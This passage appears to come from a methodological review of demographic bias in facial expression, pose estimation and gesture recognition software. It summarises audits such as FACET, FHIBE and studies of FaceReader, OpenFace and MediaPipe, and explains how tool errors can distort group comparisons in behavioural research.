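| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

These percentages depend partly on how often each group smiles in the photographs, so they are not error rates. Suppose a classifier gives a negative label to 10 per cent of smiling faces and 60 per cent of frowning faces in every group. If one group has 600 smiling and 200 frowning faces, a third of its negative labels fall on smiles. If another has 500 smiling and 250 frowning faces, a quarter do. The classifier's error rates are the same for both groups, but the result looks much like the difference between Black and White people in the table.

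The figures for smiling and neutral faces together are harder to explain in this way. They account for 84 per cent of negative labels on Black faces and 56 per cent on White ones. For an unbiased classifier to produce that difference, the ratio of smiling or neutral faces to other faces in FairFace would have to be about four times as high for Black people as for White people. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, so the classifiers probably misclassify some groups' expressions more often.

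### What annotators add

A classifier could learn such errors from the people who labelled its training photographs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) tested whether annotators label the same movements differently for men and women. They used OpenFace to find photographs with both raised cheeks and raised lip corners, and counted how many were labelled "happy".

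| Photographs | Men labelled "happy" | Women labelled "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, hand-labelled (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The differences were statistically significant in the web collections but not in the laboratory sets. The gender difference was reversed for anger. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, 29 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women were labelled "angry". Chen and Joo suggest that experts check laboratory photographs carefully, while untrained annotators of web photographs rely more on stereotypes.

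Part of the difference in happiness labels could come from OpenFace. It sometimes reports a smile when there is none, and these errors make up a larger share of the reported smiles in a group that smiles less. Women smiled more than men in the 24,600 expert-coded pictures that Chen and Joo used to check OpenFace. If false alarms and misses were equally common, 87 per cent of the smiles OpenFace reported for women were real, compared with 83 per cent for men.

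Even unbiased annotators would then label up to 4 per cent more of the women "happy". Among faces with raised lip corners, the actual difference in the three web collections was 7 to 9 percentage points, so OpenFace's errors could explain as much as half of it, but probably not all. In KDEF, men and women posed the same expressions equally often, which may be another reason why the gap did not appear there.

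Chen and Joo also trained a classifier on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy. It labelled 39 per cent of the women and 33 per cent of the men "happy". After they changed some training labels to remove the difference between the sexes, the figures were 37 and 36 per cent. They had also balanced the numbers of smiling men and women in the second training set, so the new labels may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

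They found no evidence that annotators applied the label "happy" differently by race. This doesn't rule out such a bias, because the collections mostly showed White people and the analysis of race did not cover every emotion. Khan and Stinson could not test for it because only 4 per cent of the training photographs they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones.

More varied training photographs may not be enough to correct the problem. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, repeatedly trained classifiers while varying one racial group's share of the photographs. With a small set of posed pictures of children, adding children from a missing group raised the classifiers' score for that group by 27 points on average. With a much larger sample from AffectNet, changing the group's share made no visible difference. Fan and colleagues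 suggest biased annotation as one reason, since people tend to read expressions less accurately on faces of other races.

### Caucasian and East Asian faces

Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) made the most direct comparison of tools that psychologists use, in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*. They tested FaceReader 9 and DeepFace, a free package, on posed photographs from two Western and two Taiwanese collections. Among photographs whose expression all human raters agreed on, FaceReader correctly classified 100 per cent of the 89 Caucasian faces and 85 per cent of the 173 East Asian faces. DeepFace correctly classified 87 and 71 per cent, respectively.

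FaceReader made errors on East Asian faces even though Li and colleagues used the model its maker provides for East Asian people. They used the general model for the Western faces.

They then included photographs with at least 90 per cent agreement, which gave them enough pictures to compare four expressions.

| Expression | Photographs (East Asian / Western) | FaceReader (East Asian / Western) | DeepFace (East Asian / Western) |
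|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 268 / 98 | 95.5% / 100% | 88.5% / 100% |
| Surprised | 117 / 44 | 93.2% / 100% | 65.2% / 68.2% |
| Angry | 34 / 56 | 64.7% / 98.2% | 61.8% / 85.7% |
| Sad | 46 / 43 | 58.7% / 100% | 47.8% / 79.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the programs violate measurement invariance, because the same expression leads to different results in different racial groups. Their conclusion depends on the photographs showing equally clear expressions across groups, and there are reasons to doubt that they did.

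FaceReader performed very differently on the two Taiwanese collections, recognising 17 of 19 angry faces in the one posed by professional performers but only 5 of 15 in the other. For the second collection, "agreement" meant that the average ratings of four groups of people matched, which can happen even when many individuals find a picture unclear. For the Western collections, it meant that at least 90 per cent of more than 270 individual raters chose the same emotion.

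The collections also differed in age, as only the Taiwanese ones included older adults. FaceReader was right for 77 per cent of the older faces and 92 per cent of the young ones. Leaving out the older adults reduces the gap between East Asian and Western faces from 11 percentage points to 8.

The gap also looks smaller than it is because the two sets of photographs contain different mixes of expressions. Angry and sad faces, which the software classifies less accurately, made up 41 per cent of the Western photographs but only 17 per cent of the East Asian ones. If young East Asian faces had the same mix of expressions as the Western set, FaceReader's accuracy on them would be about 88 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent on Western faces. Age and the mix of expressions therefore don't explain this gap of about 12 points, though differences in how clearly people posed still could.

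In Li and colleagues' data, DeepFace missed 30 of 261 happy East Asian faces and FaceReader missed 12 of 268, while neither missed any of the 98 happy Western faces. Li and colleagues call happiness scores invariant and consider them accurate enough for research across cultures, but the DeepFace figures don't support that. Smiles are safer to measure than sadness or anger, but a cross-cultural study of smiling could still find a small difference caused by the software.

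The results apply to FaceReader 9 and DeepFace 0.0.79 and may not hold for later versions.

### Action units in the 2022 audit

Pahl and colleagues presented their audit of action-unit detectors at the 2022 FAccT conference on fairness in computing. They tested OpenFace 2 and NISL2020, a research model, on several collections of expert-coded video. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is

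2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A score of 1 is perfect. The two programs' scores can't be compared directly, because they come from different videos and partly different movements.

| Group | OpenFace: people | OpenFace: F1 | NISL2020: people | NISL2020: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 20 | 0.448 | 53 | 0.541 |
| Asian | 7 | 0.301 | 73 | 0.640 |
| Euro-American | 121 | 0.374 | 295 | 0.573 |
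| Hispanic | 7 | 0.282 | 23 | 0.587 |

OpenFace did best on African-Americans and NISL2020 did worst on them, although Euro-Americans dominated the training data.

F1 also depends on how often people make a movement. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of smiles and reports a smile in 10 per cent of unsmiling frames. Its F1 score is 0.79 for people who smile 30 per cent of the time, but only 0.43 for people who smile 5 per cent of the time. F1 can therefore differ between groups even when sensitivity and specificity are the same.

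The largest racial difference arose in face detection, before NISL2020 analysed any movement. The detector found 49 per cent of African-American faces and 95 per cent of the others. In one collection with soft lighting and a dark blue background, it found 20 per cent of African-American women and 7 per cent of African-American men. When Pahl and colleagues counted missed faces as errors, the F1 score for African-Americans fell from 0.541 to 0.184.

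Glasses also affected OpenFace's score for the cheek raiser, a movement that changes the skin around the eyes. The score was 0.49 for people without glasses and 0.31 for people with them. If glasses are more common in one group, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference in smiling.

### What the makers report

The companies that make FaceReader and AFFDEX have published their own figures. These figures often cover more people than academic tests do, but the companies chose the data and measures and have an interest in the outcome.

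Noldus, which sells FaceReader, reports that its East Asian model performs about 10 per cent better on Asian faces than its general model, according to Hsu and Sato. Li and colleagues still found a gap when they used the East Asian model.

*Fairness in Facial Analysis* (Gudi, 2026), a white paper for Noldus, tested FaceReader on about 800 laboratory photographs of young American adults. The software was right for about 80 per cent of Caucasian and Hispanic faces and 75 per cent of Black and Asian faces. If each pair of groups made up half the photographs, the margin of error on this 5-point difference is about 6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no gap to an 11-point gap.

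Gudi also tested about 3,100 selfies taken by some 125 people in everyday conditions. Accuracy for action units ranged from 64 per cent for South Asian people to 69 per cent for Caucasian people. Accuracy for emotions differed by no more than about 4 percentage points between groups. Gudi doesn't say whether the tests used the East Asian model, so the results are hard to compare with those of Li and colleagues.

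Human raters showed a similar pattern to FaceReader on the laboratory photographs, and Gudi takes this as a sign that the software has the same difficulties as people instead of adding its own. That may be right, but an error still distorts a researcher's comparison between groups even if people make it too.

Noldus has also published a validation of FaceReader 9 on FairFace. Gudi describes the validation as a study of how well the software models faces across ethnicities and genders. FairFace has no expression labels, so the validation can't show whether FaceReader recognises expressions equally well across these groups.

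The figures for AFFDEX come from 8,200 webcam videos of people watching advertisements. Bishay and colleagues compared the old and new versions.

| Group | Face tracked, 1.0 | Face tracked, 2.0 | Action-unit score, 1.0 | Action-unit score, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.6% | 94.2% | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| Caucasian | 92.4% | 96.1% | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| East Asian | 94.0% | 96.4% | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| Latin | 96.8% | 98.7% | 83.4 | 85.4 |
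| South Asian | 93.8% | 98.0% | 76.4 | 84.3 |

The gap in action-unit scores between the best- and worst-scoring groups shrank from 7.1 to 2.3 points. This is the most encouraging result for any of these tools, especially because the expressions were spontaneous. It also shows how much a finding about bias can depend on the version of the tool.

The action-unit score is the chance, in per cent, that a frame with a movement gets a higher value than a frame without it. It measures ranking within a group, not error rates at a fixed cut-off. Suppose resting faces average 0.2 in one group and 0.3 in another, smiling faces average 0.5 and 0.6, and all the standard deviations are 0.1. The score is the same for both groups, but a cut-off that labels 2 per cent of resting faces as smiles in the first group labels 15 per cent as smiles in the second. Bishay and colleagues set their cut-offs to give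 2 per cent false alarms across all groups combined, and don't report the rate for each group.

### Skin colour or face shape?

Two real people never make exactly the same expression, which complicates all these comparisons. *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces* (Raina, Monares and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using software-generated faces. The faces were male, with African or European features, and each had a lighter and a darker version. The researchers applied ten facial movements to them at set strengths, so any difference in results between the two versions of a face must come from skin colour.

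A model trained to detect movements related to pain gave different scores to the lighter-skinned and darker-skinned versions of two face shapes for about half the movements. The darker versions of both shapes scored higher for a raised upper lip, while the lighter ones scored higher for tightened eyelids. Neither skin colour had an advantage overall.

*Exploring the Racial Bias in Pain Detection with a Computer Vision Model* reports a related result from the same kind of synthetic face. The model detected some movements more easily in African faces, even though it had been trained mostly on White ones. A shortage of Black faces in the training data can't explain this difference, so skin colour and face shape must affect how easily the model detects some movements.

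Raina and colleagues also tested emotion classifiers on synthetic faces with no movement. An Intel classifier gave higher anger scores to the darker version of African faces than to the lighter version. Skin colour made no reliable difference on European faces, so a test that varied skin colour only on those faces would have missed the effect. This is also the clearest case of software detecting anger in a resting face, since the faces had no expression to misjudge.

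The evidence is narrow, however, because each skin-colour comparison for a movement rests on at most six pairs of pictures, all of men. The face detector also missed some of the darker faces, so the researchers had to copy the face positions from the lighter versions. Synthetic skin may reflect light differently from real skin, and webcam footage has noise and poor exposure that these pictures lacked.

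### Older faces and clinical groups

Accuracy was lower for older people in almost every test that included them. AFFDEX 2.0's action-unit score was 86.6 for people aged 55 to 64 and 71.0 for those aged 65 and over, a far larger gap than any between ethnic groups. Gudi found that FaceReader's emotion accuracy was about 6 points lower for people aged 45 to 60 than for the youngest adults, and its action-unit accuracy about 2 points lower. Nobody in that test was over 60, so it doesn't cover the ages at which AFFDEX scored lowest.

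Pahl and colleagues call age the strongest bias in their audit. NISL2020's F1 score fell from 0.60 for people aged 25 to 34 to 0.30 for those aged 45 to 54. But many of the older people came from a dataset of poor-quality images of patients with shoulder pain, and the OpenFace results above age 55 are based on two people. The audit provides evidence of a disadvantage for older faces but a poor estimate of its size.

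Wrinkles are a plausible cause of errors on older faces. Lowering the brows makes vertical lines between them, and raising the upper lip deepens the fold beside the nose. Age leaves similar lines on a resting face. In the Taiwanese photographs, FaceReader recognised 19 of 22 angry faces of young adults and only 3 of 12 of older adults. This difference is consistent with wrinkles hiding facial movements, though older adults may also have posed anger less clearly.

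Such errors can affect the care of people with dementia, because some can't describe their pain and staff have to judge it from their faces. Prkachin and Hammal cite a review of 37 studies in which the same few movements, including lowered brows and tightened eyelids, marked pain in people with and without cognitive impairment. Trained observers can therefore see the expression in both groups.

Software may still miss it. Pahl and colleagues mention a small study of cognitively impaired patients by Taati and others, who warned that most training data show young, healthy people. Testing a detector on healthy older volunteers isn't enough, because it could work on them and still fail on people with dementia for other reasons, such as a lowered head.

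Facial palsy creates a different problem, because one side of the face moves less. AFFDEX defines a smirk as a one-sided pull or dimple at the corner of the mouth, and a full smile from someone with palsy on one side could fit that definition. FaceReader 9 scores the left and right sides separately, so a researcher can at least see the asymmetry. Subtracting a neutral face can remove a constant droop but can't restore the missing movement. None of the studies discussed here measured how often these tools fail for people with palsy.

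Studies of autistic people have often used software to measure expressions, and several report weaker smiles than in non-autistic people. *Hugging Rain Man* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) questions whether tools trained on adults are accurate enough for autistic children. Children's faces are proportioned differently from adults' and have more fat under the skin and fewer wrinkles, so the same movement can look different.

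To provide better data, Ji and colleagues had experts code about 130,000 frames of 66 autistic and 32 typically developing children. The autistic children used more varied combinations of movements for the same emotion, so a lower happiness score for them isn't necessarily an error. But an emotion classifier trained on typical expressions could miss an unusual smile and give a lower score to children who had only shown happiness differently. Scores for separate movements would be more informative than emotion labels.

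### A separate model for each group

Researchers can respond to these errors by using a model made for the group they are studying. FaceReader offers models for East Asian people, older people and children alongside its general one. Using a better-fitting model has few drawbacks when a study covers a single group, such as Japanese adults before and after a treatment.

Comparing groups is harder, because the researcher then measures each group with a different instrument. Suppose the general model gives a moderate smile an intensity of 0.5 and the East Asian model gives the same smile 0.6. Both recognise it as a smile, so an accuracy test would show no problem. But if both groups smiled equally, a study that used each model for the matching group would report that East Asian participants smiled more strongly. Using the general model for everyone keeps the instrument the same, but that model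 may still miss more smiles in one group.

Separate cut-offs within one model raise a similar issue. OpenFace detected lowered brows correctly in 93 per cent of women's pictures and 85 per cent of men's, so Chen and Joo chose a different cut-off for each sex. Accuracy then came to about 86 per cent for both, almost entirely because it fell for women, so the measurements were worse overall.

Researchers also have to decide which model to use for each participant. A 70-year-old Taiwanese participant could fit either the East Asian model or the older adults' model, and no model is an obvious fit for a participant with one Japanese and one Dutch parent. If researchers assign models by appearance, their own judgement of race affects the measurement.

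As with blink thresholds, a personal baseline avoids these choices. Researchers can ask every participant to hold a neutral face for a few seconds at the start, so the baseline doesn't depend on how much the person smiles later. This corrects for low brows or permanent folds, but not for movements that the software detects less well on some faces.

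## Bodies and hands: pose estimation and gesture recognition

Linguists who study gesture want to know when a hand starts to move relative to a word, how far and how fast it travels, and what shape it takes. Developmental scientists record when an infant reaches or points. Many of these researchers now use pose estimators to track the joints, which are harder to locate than the corner of an eye because clothes cover most of them and the hands often pass in front of the body.

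### How the software finds a wrist

Many pose estimators start with a person detector, which draws a box around each person. The software crops the picture to each box and passes the crop to a neural network, which computes a heat map for each joint, as OpenFace 3.0 does for each facial landmark. The peak of the map gives the joint's position, and the height of the peak can serve as the confidence score for that position. Even when a thick coat hides an elbow, the network places it where elbows tended to be in similar training pictures.

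OpenPose detects every wrist, elbow and knee in the whole picture, without first drawing a box around each person, and then joins the ones that belong to the same person. When two people sit close together, it can attach one person's hand to the other's arm.

COCO, the photo collection used to train many of these networks, has a standard set of 17 body points that stops at the wrists and ankles, so handshapes need a separate model. *Virtual agents as a scalable tool for diverse, robust gesture recognition* (Loy, Trujillo and Roelofsen, 2026) describes the one in MediaPipe, which detects a palm and then places 21 points on the hand, each with an estimated depth. If it detects no hand, it returns no points.

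### From points to gestures

Researchers usually compute four things from these points:

- Onset is the first frame in which the wrist moves faster than a set speed.
- Size is the greatest distance between the wrist and its resting position, or the total length of its path. Dividing by the width of the shoulders corrects for how far the person sits from the camera.
- Speed is the distance between the wrist's positions in successive frames, multiplied by the frame rate.
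- Handshape is the label that a classifier gives to the arrangement of the hand points.

Small errors affect these measures very differently. Suppose two participants, Iris and Joel, rest their hands in their laps for ten seconds while a camera records them at 30 frames a second. Iris's tracked wrist point jitters with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm in each direction. Joel wears loose dark sleeves on a dark chair, and his wrist point jitters by 0.2 cm.

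| | Iris | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the motionless hand | 5.3 cm/s | 10.6 cm/s |
| Length of its path in ten seconds | 53 cm | 106 cm |
| Frames in which it moves faster than 15 cm/s | 0.2% | 21% |

With a cut-off of 15 cm/s, the onset rule would falsely detect a gesture from Joel almost immediately. His recorded path is also half a metre longer than Iris's, although neither has moved. The greatest distance from the resting position is a much safer measure, since a few millimetres of jitter hardly change the distance recorded for a 30 cm gesture.

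Averaging the position over five frames would cut these false speeds to a fifth of their size, if the jitter is independent from frame to frame. It would also blur the start of each gesture over a sixth of a second, which matters in a study of whether gestures begin before the words they accompany.

Dividing by shoulder width to correct for camera distance can create a group difference even when every tracked point is exactly right. If two people each raise a hand by 40 cm, the gesture measures 1.11 shoulder widths for the one whose shoulders are 36 cm wide and 0.91 for the one whose shoulders are 44 cm wide. Women have narrower shoulders on average, so the same movement would look larger for women than for men. A padded coat that pushes the shoulder points 10 per cent further apart makes every gesture look 9 per cent smaller, and turning the torso 40 degrees away from the camera makes gestures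 look 31 per cent larger.

### Badly placed boxes

Errors can start when the software draws a box around the person, before it looks for any joints. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) tested person detectors on about 32,000 photographs from Meta's collections. Reviewers drew boxes around 50,000 people by hand, and three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the Monk scale.

The table shows recall, the share of people each detector found, for the lightest and darkest of the ten skin tones. Auditors use the same overlap measure for face detectors. The last row for each detector averages recall over ten overlap levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

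| Detector | Overlap required | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.75 | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | average | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| DETR | 0.5 | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| DETR | 0.75 | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| DETR | average | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The darkest group has roughly 1,200 people, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 4.6 points for Faster R-CNN at an overlap of 0.75. DETR's average stayed between 83.6 and 84.6 per cent for the eight skin tones between the lightest and darkest, so much of the difference comes from the two ends of the scale.

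Even at the loosest criterion, where the gaps look negligible, Faster R-CNN missed people with the darkest skin about twice as often as those with the lightest (3.5 against 1.6 per cent).

The stricter criterion matters more for gesture research. If a person's body is 120 pixels wide in an image and an arm stretched out sideways adds another 80, a box that covers the body but cuts off the arm has an overlap of 120/200, or 0.6, with the correct box. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but the pose estimator receives an image without the arm. A box that changes size from frame to frame can also make the joints appear to move.

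Skin colour may not be the direct cause. Gustafson and colleagues compared the three lightest skin tones with the three darkest within each hair type. Among people with straight, wavy or curly hair, Faster R-CNN's recall at an overlap of 0.75 differed by one point or less. Recall was lower for darker skin by 6 points among people with coily hair, 9 among those with dreadlocks and 10 among bald people. Hair texture can't explain the gap among bald people, so clothing, lighting or the setting may have differed too. The figures for dreadlocks are uncertain because only 296 people in the whole collection had them.

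### The opposite result from Sony's benchmark

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, present FHIBE, a collection that Sony AI built to test image software for bias. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. They agreed to this use, received payment and reported their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone. The team ran the same four detectors on FHIBE and on FACET. These are the average recall figures, on a scale from 0 to 1:

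| Detector | FACET: lightest skin | FACET: darkest skin | FHIBE: lightest skin | FHIBE: darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DDOD | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

All four detectors did worse on the darkest skin than on lighter skin in FACET, but better in FHIBE. The detectors were the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from the photographs.

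Xiang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN did better when more of the person's joints were visible. Among photographs with many visible joints, its recall no longer differed significantly by skin tone. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares photographs from Angola, which gave the best results, with those from Morocco. The median Angolan photograph showed 30 of the 33 marked points, while the median Moroccan photograph showed 25. People in the Angolan photographs were also closer to the camera and nearer the middle of the frame.

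This is good evidence that framing can produce a skin tone gap in either direction. It doesn't prove that skin tone has no effect of its own, because a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of photographs. Filming everyone from the same distance in a laboratory removes much of this problem, but in a study on home webcams, one group may sit closer to the camera or have more of the body in view.

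Other people in the picture can affect detection performance more than skin tone does. For Faster R-CNN on FHIBE, median performance was 10 per cent lower for the worst skin tone group than for the best, but 30 per cent lower for people hugging than for people alone. The bounding boxes of two people hugging typically overlapped by about half. An infant on a parent's lap overlaps with the parent similarly, so developmental studies may lose more data because of how participants are seated than because of their appearance.

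The results by sex are inconsistent. On FHIBE, the four detectors did 1 to 3 points better on people who use "he" than on people who use "she". On MIAP, a set of web photographs, they did 2 to 6 points better on people whom annotators perceived as female. The detailed labels in FHIBE can sometimes suggest a cause. For example, RetinaFace, a face detector, did slightly worse on men, partly because more of them were bald.

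### Joint positions in FHIBE

FHIBE also tested three pose estimators, PoseResNet, HRNet and ViTPose, counting a joint as correct if the estimate fell within half a head length of the true position. Every model scored 0.98 or 0.99 for every skin tone group, and did as well on people aged 60 and over as on younger adults. The only visible gap was for people with ancestry in Oceania, for whom HRNet scored 0.93, but this group had just 96 photographs.

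These scores rule out a large disadvantage for dark skin in photographs of this kind, but the tolerance is too wide to detect some differences that would matter in a gesture study. If the head segment is 20 cm long, a wrist can be 10 cm off and still count as correct. If the wrist error averaged 2 cm in one group and 4 cm in another, and was equally likely in every direction, the first group would score 1.00 and the second 0.99.

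The test also made the task easier in two ways. The team gave the pose estimators correct bounding boxes, so a detector that cut off an arm could not affect the result. Most of the photographs had to show the whole body, whereas a webcam often shows only the head, chest and part of the arms.

FHIBE marks three knuckles on each hand, too few to describe a handshape. It includes no children. The participants reported height, weight and disability, but Sony AI releases only totals to protect their privacy, so other researchers can't use FHIBE to compare errors by body size or disability.

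Children would also need a separate tolerance. A child's head is larger relative to the arms than an adult's, so half a head length allows a proportionally larger error.

FACET and FHIBE did not test OpenPose, MediaPipe's hand model or the markerless motion-capture systems that movement scientists use. Face studies, by contrast, have tested OpenFace and FaceReader, which psychologists run on their videos. Applying the body results to a gesture study therefore requires the extra assumption that the researcher's tool behaves like the general-purpose models in the benchmarks.

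### The standard body in motion capture

Benchmarks can also be based on a narrow range of bodies. Motion capture records movement with markers or other sensors, and often supplies the "true" joint positions for training and testing pose estimators. Sloane, Jacobs and Moss (2025), in *Making Bodies*, trace some of its measurements to cockpit design research for the US Air Force. A 1955 study estimated the properties of body segments from the cadavers of eight older White men, and a similar study in 1975 used six cadavers. Later developers treated these figures as true of human bodies in general.

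More recent datasets also have limits. Human3.6M, a common training and test set, takes its joint positions from a Vicon marker system, which fits a standard skeleton to the markers using a proprietary method. MPI-INF-3DHP has eight people. The body shapes in SURREAL, a set of computer-generated people, come from a survey of civilians in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy. The survey's designers chose the Netherlands and Italy because their populations were among the tallest and shortest in NATO, respectively.

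Sloane and colleagues object most to how developers use these sets to check new tools. A pose estimator scores well if it reproduces the joint positions in Human3.6M. Developers may then call the tool validated, even though the score doesn't measure how well it works on people unlike the actors in that dataset, such as young children or people who walk with a frame.

This criticism of the tests is stronger than the argument based on cadaver data. Those data matter when a researcher calculates the forces in a movement, but much less when the researcher needs to know when a wrist began to rise. The versions of PoseResNet, HRNet and ViTPose that Sony AI tested were trained on COCO photographs, so their skeletons did not come from Vicon's. Sloane and colleagues also don't measure how much larger the errors are for people the standard body doesn't represent.

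SURREAL found that performance varied with clothes typical of particular cultures and genders. A long skirt or robe hides the hips and knees, which would explain errors at those joints, and wide sleeves could hide the elbows and wrists.

### Missing limbs, tremor and wheelchairs

Almost every pose estimator is designed for a body with two arms and two legs. The network computes a heat map for the left wrist whether or not the person has one, and every map has a highest point that the software can report as the wrist. For someone whose left arm ends at the elbow, the software may place a wrist on the end of the arm, on the other hand or on the furniture. A low confidence score might reveal the error, but it could also mean that the hand is behind the person's back. The labels in FHIBE have the same ambiguity, because they mark each joint only as visible or not visible.

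A wheelchair's frame and armrests can hide the hips, which some researchers use to measure torso length and scale the size of gestures. The user's hands may also rest on the wheels, so a rule that takes the lap as the resting position would measure every gesture from the wrong place.

*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) predicts that gesture recognition will often fail for people with limb differences, tremor or spastic movement. It adds that a person's gestures can change with fatigue over a session and with the timing of medication within a day. These expectations are based on reasoning, not measured error rates. They suggest that a researcher who tests patients in the morning and a comparison group in the afternoon could mistake the effect of medication for a difference between the groups.

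Tremor is real movement, so even a perfect pose estimator would record it, and the software could count it as gesture. If a hand shakes five times a second and moves one centimetre to either side, its measured speed at 30 frames a second repeatedly rises to at least 26 cm/s and falls to 15 cm/s or less. With the 15 cm/s cut-off used for Iris and Joel, the software would continually report new gestures while the person sat at rest. The five-frame average that helps with Joel's jitter would reduce this tremor to a fifth of its true size, which would help in a study of gesture but remove most of the signal in a study of tremor.

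Designers of gesture-controlled devices can let each user make a different gesture. *AdaptaFace* (2026), a paper on facial gestures, cites projects in which people with dystonia or limited movement designed gestures that suited them. It also cites *Beyond Accuracy*, an audit of facial-gesture recognition for people with motor impairments. Behavioural researchers can't adapt gestures to the software in this way, because asking participants to use gestures it recognises would change the behaviour under study.

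### Signers and sign recognition

Signing is hard to track because fingers touch and hide one another, fast movements blur, and a small change in handshape can change the meaning. Signers also differ in handedness. Loy and colleagues describe a model for detecting signing that relied mainly on the wrists, and more on the right wrist than the left. Its developers thought this might be because most people are right-handed. If so, the model could miss more signing by left-handers. A researcher could check by running the model on both the original video and its mirror image.

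*Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (2024) examines recognition models trained on ASL Citizen, a collection of videos of single signs in American Sign Language. Someone films a sign, and the software looks for the matching dictionary entry. The study relates the results to who the signers are, the linguistic features of each sign, and the properties of the video.

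It is important to consider signer demographics, video quality and the signs recorded together, because they can easily be correlated. If older signers happened to use worse cameras, comparing accuracy by age alone would make errors caused by poor video look like an effect of age. If one group recorded more of the signs that look alike, recognition accuracy for that group would be lower even with identical cameras.

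The usual checks for bias in language software don't transfer to signing. Researchers often test English-language software by changing "he" to "she", but pronouns in American Sign Language have no gender. The study therefore also released the signers' demographic data, so other teams can compare new models by group.

### Virtual agents as test participants

A hand is easiest to track when it stands out from the background, which in conversation is often the speaker's own shirt. Dark hands in front of a black shirt and pale hands in front of a beige one both give poor contrast, so the risk of poor tracking depends on the combination of skin and clothing. Loy and colleagues cite one hand-tracking method whose developers reported that it worked for different skin tones except in "extreme" cases. It often failed in poor conditions, probably because parts of the image were overexposed.

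Testing such combinations on real people would take many recordings, and nobody makes a gesture exactly the same way twice. Loy and colleagues instead used virtual agents, or computer-generated people. They recorded one person in a motion-capture suit and gloves making everyday gestures and the Signal for Help, a hand sign for victims of domestic violence. To make the signal, a person shows an open palm, tucks in the thumb and closes the fingers over it.

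The team transferred the 36 recordings to eight agents, four male and four female, and placed them in bright and dark versions of a home and a city scene, and in front of a plain grey background. They trained MediaPipe's gesture recogniser on the resulting pictures to distinguish the three handshapes in the signal from all others. The table shows how many examples of each handshape the recogniser identified in pictures held back from training.

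| | Plain background, good light | All backgrounds and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Open palm | 84% | 79% |
| Thumb tucked in | 86% | 78% |
| Fingers closed over thumb | 91% | 56% |
| Any other handshape | 64% | 54% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.9% | 71.6% |

Recognition fell most for the closed hand, which had been the easiest to recognise against the plain background. A linguist who compared participants in a tidy laboratory with others in cluttered homes could therefore wrongly conclude that people close their hands less at home.

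The overall drop of 14 points doesn't measure the effect of clutter and poor light alone, because the two columns come from separately trained models and the varied pictures also included more difficult camera angles. Every picture shows the same person's movements, so the agents add variety in appearance but very little in gesture.

Loy and colleagues varied skin tone across their eight agents, which cover the Monk scale with the two lightest tones merged into one and the two darkest into another. But the paper gives no accuracy figures by skin tone, so readers can't tell whether the recogniser worked equally well for all of them. Even with those figures, comparing the agents would not isolate the effect of skin tone, because each tone belongs to a single agent with its own clothes and hair. A better test would change one agent's skin and keep everything else the same, as Raina and colleagues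 did with synthetic faces.

The accuracy figures also leave out every picture in which MediaPipe found no hand, because the training program discards those pictures. This can hide a large difference between people. Suppose the software finds the hand in 95 per cent of one person's frames and 70 per cent of another's, and correctly labels 86 per cent of the detected hands for both. The published accuracy would be 86 per cent for both people, but the software would have correctly labelled 82 per cent of all the first person's frames and 60 per cent of the second's.

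The team then tested the recogniser on 432 photographs of themselves. Its accuracy for the three handshapes in the signal ranged from 72 to 95 per cent, which is encouraging for software trained only on virtual agents. However, it recognised just 2 per cent of the other handshapes as "other", and only 54 per cent of the hands it labelled as closed over the thumb really were. Anyone who used it to count closed hands in ordinary conversation would get many false positives.

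On 64 public videos, the software had to detect the last two handshapes of the signal in the right order. Requiring this sequence removed the false alarms, with none in the 28 videos that did not contain the signal, but the software found the signal in only 19 of the 36 that did. The version trained only on the plain background found it in 11 of those 36, though it also used different training settings.

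## How tool errors change research findings

A missed face or a false blink is an error in one frame, but researchers compare scores calculated from many frames, such as blinks per minute, between groups or conditions. Some frame errors cancel out in the calculation or comparison, and others affect the published result.

### The error model

One equation covers most of what can go wrong with a score:

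observed score = *a* + *b* × true score + noise

Here *a* is a constant that the tool adds to everybody's score, and *b* is how much the observed score changes when the true score changes by one unit. The noise varies at random and averages zero. A perfect tool would have an *a* of 0, a *b* of 1 and no noise.

If a tool detects 80 per cent of real blinks and adds three false ones a minute, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.8. On average, it reports 11 blinks a minute for someone who blinks 10 times, 15 for someone who blinks 15 times and 19 for someone who blinks 20 times. In a test on people who blink 15 times a minute, the tool's average would be exactly right.

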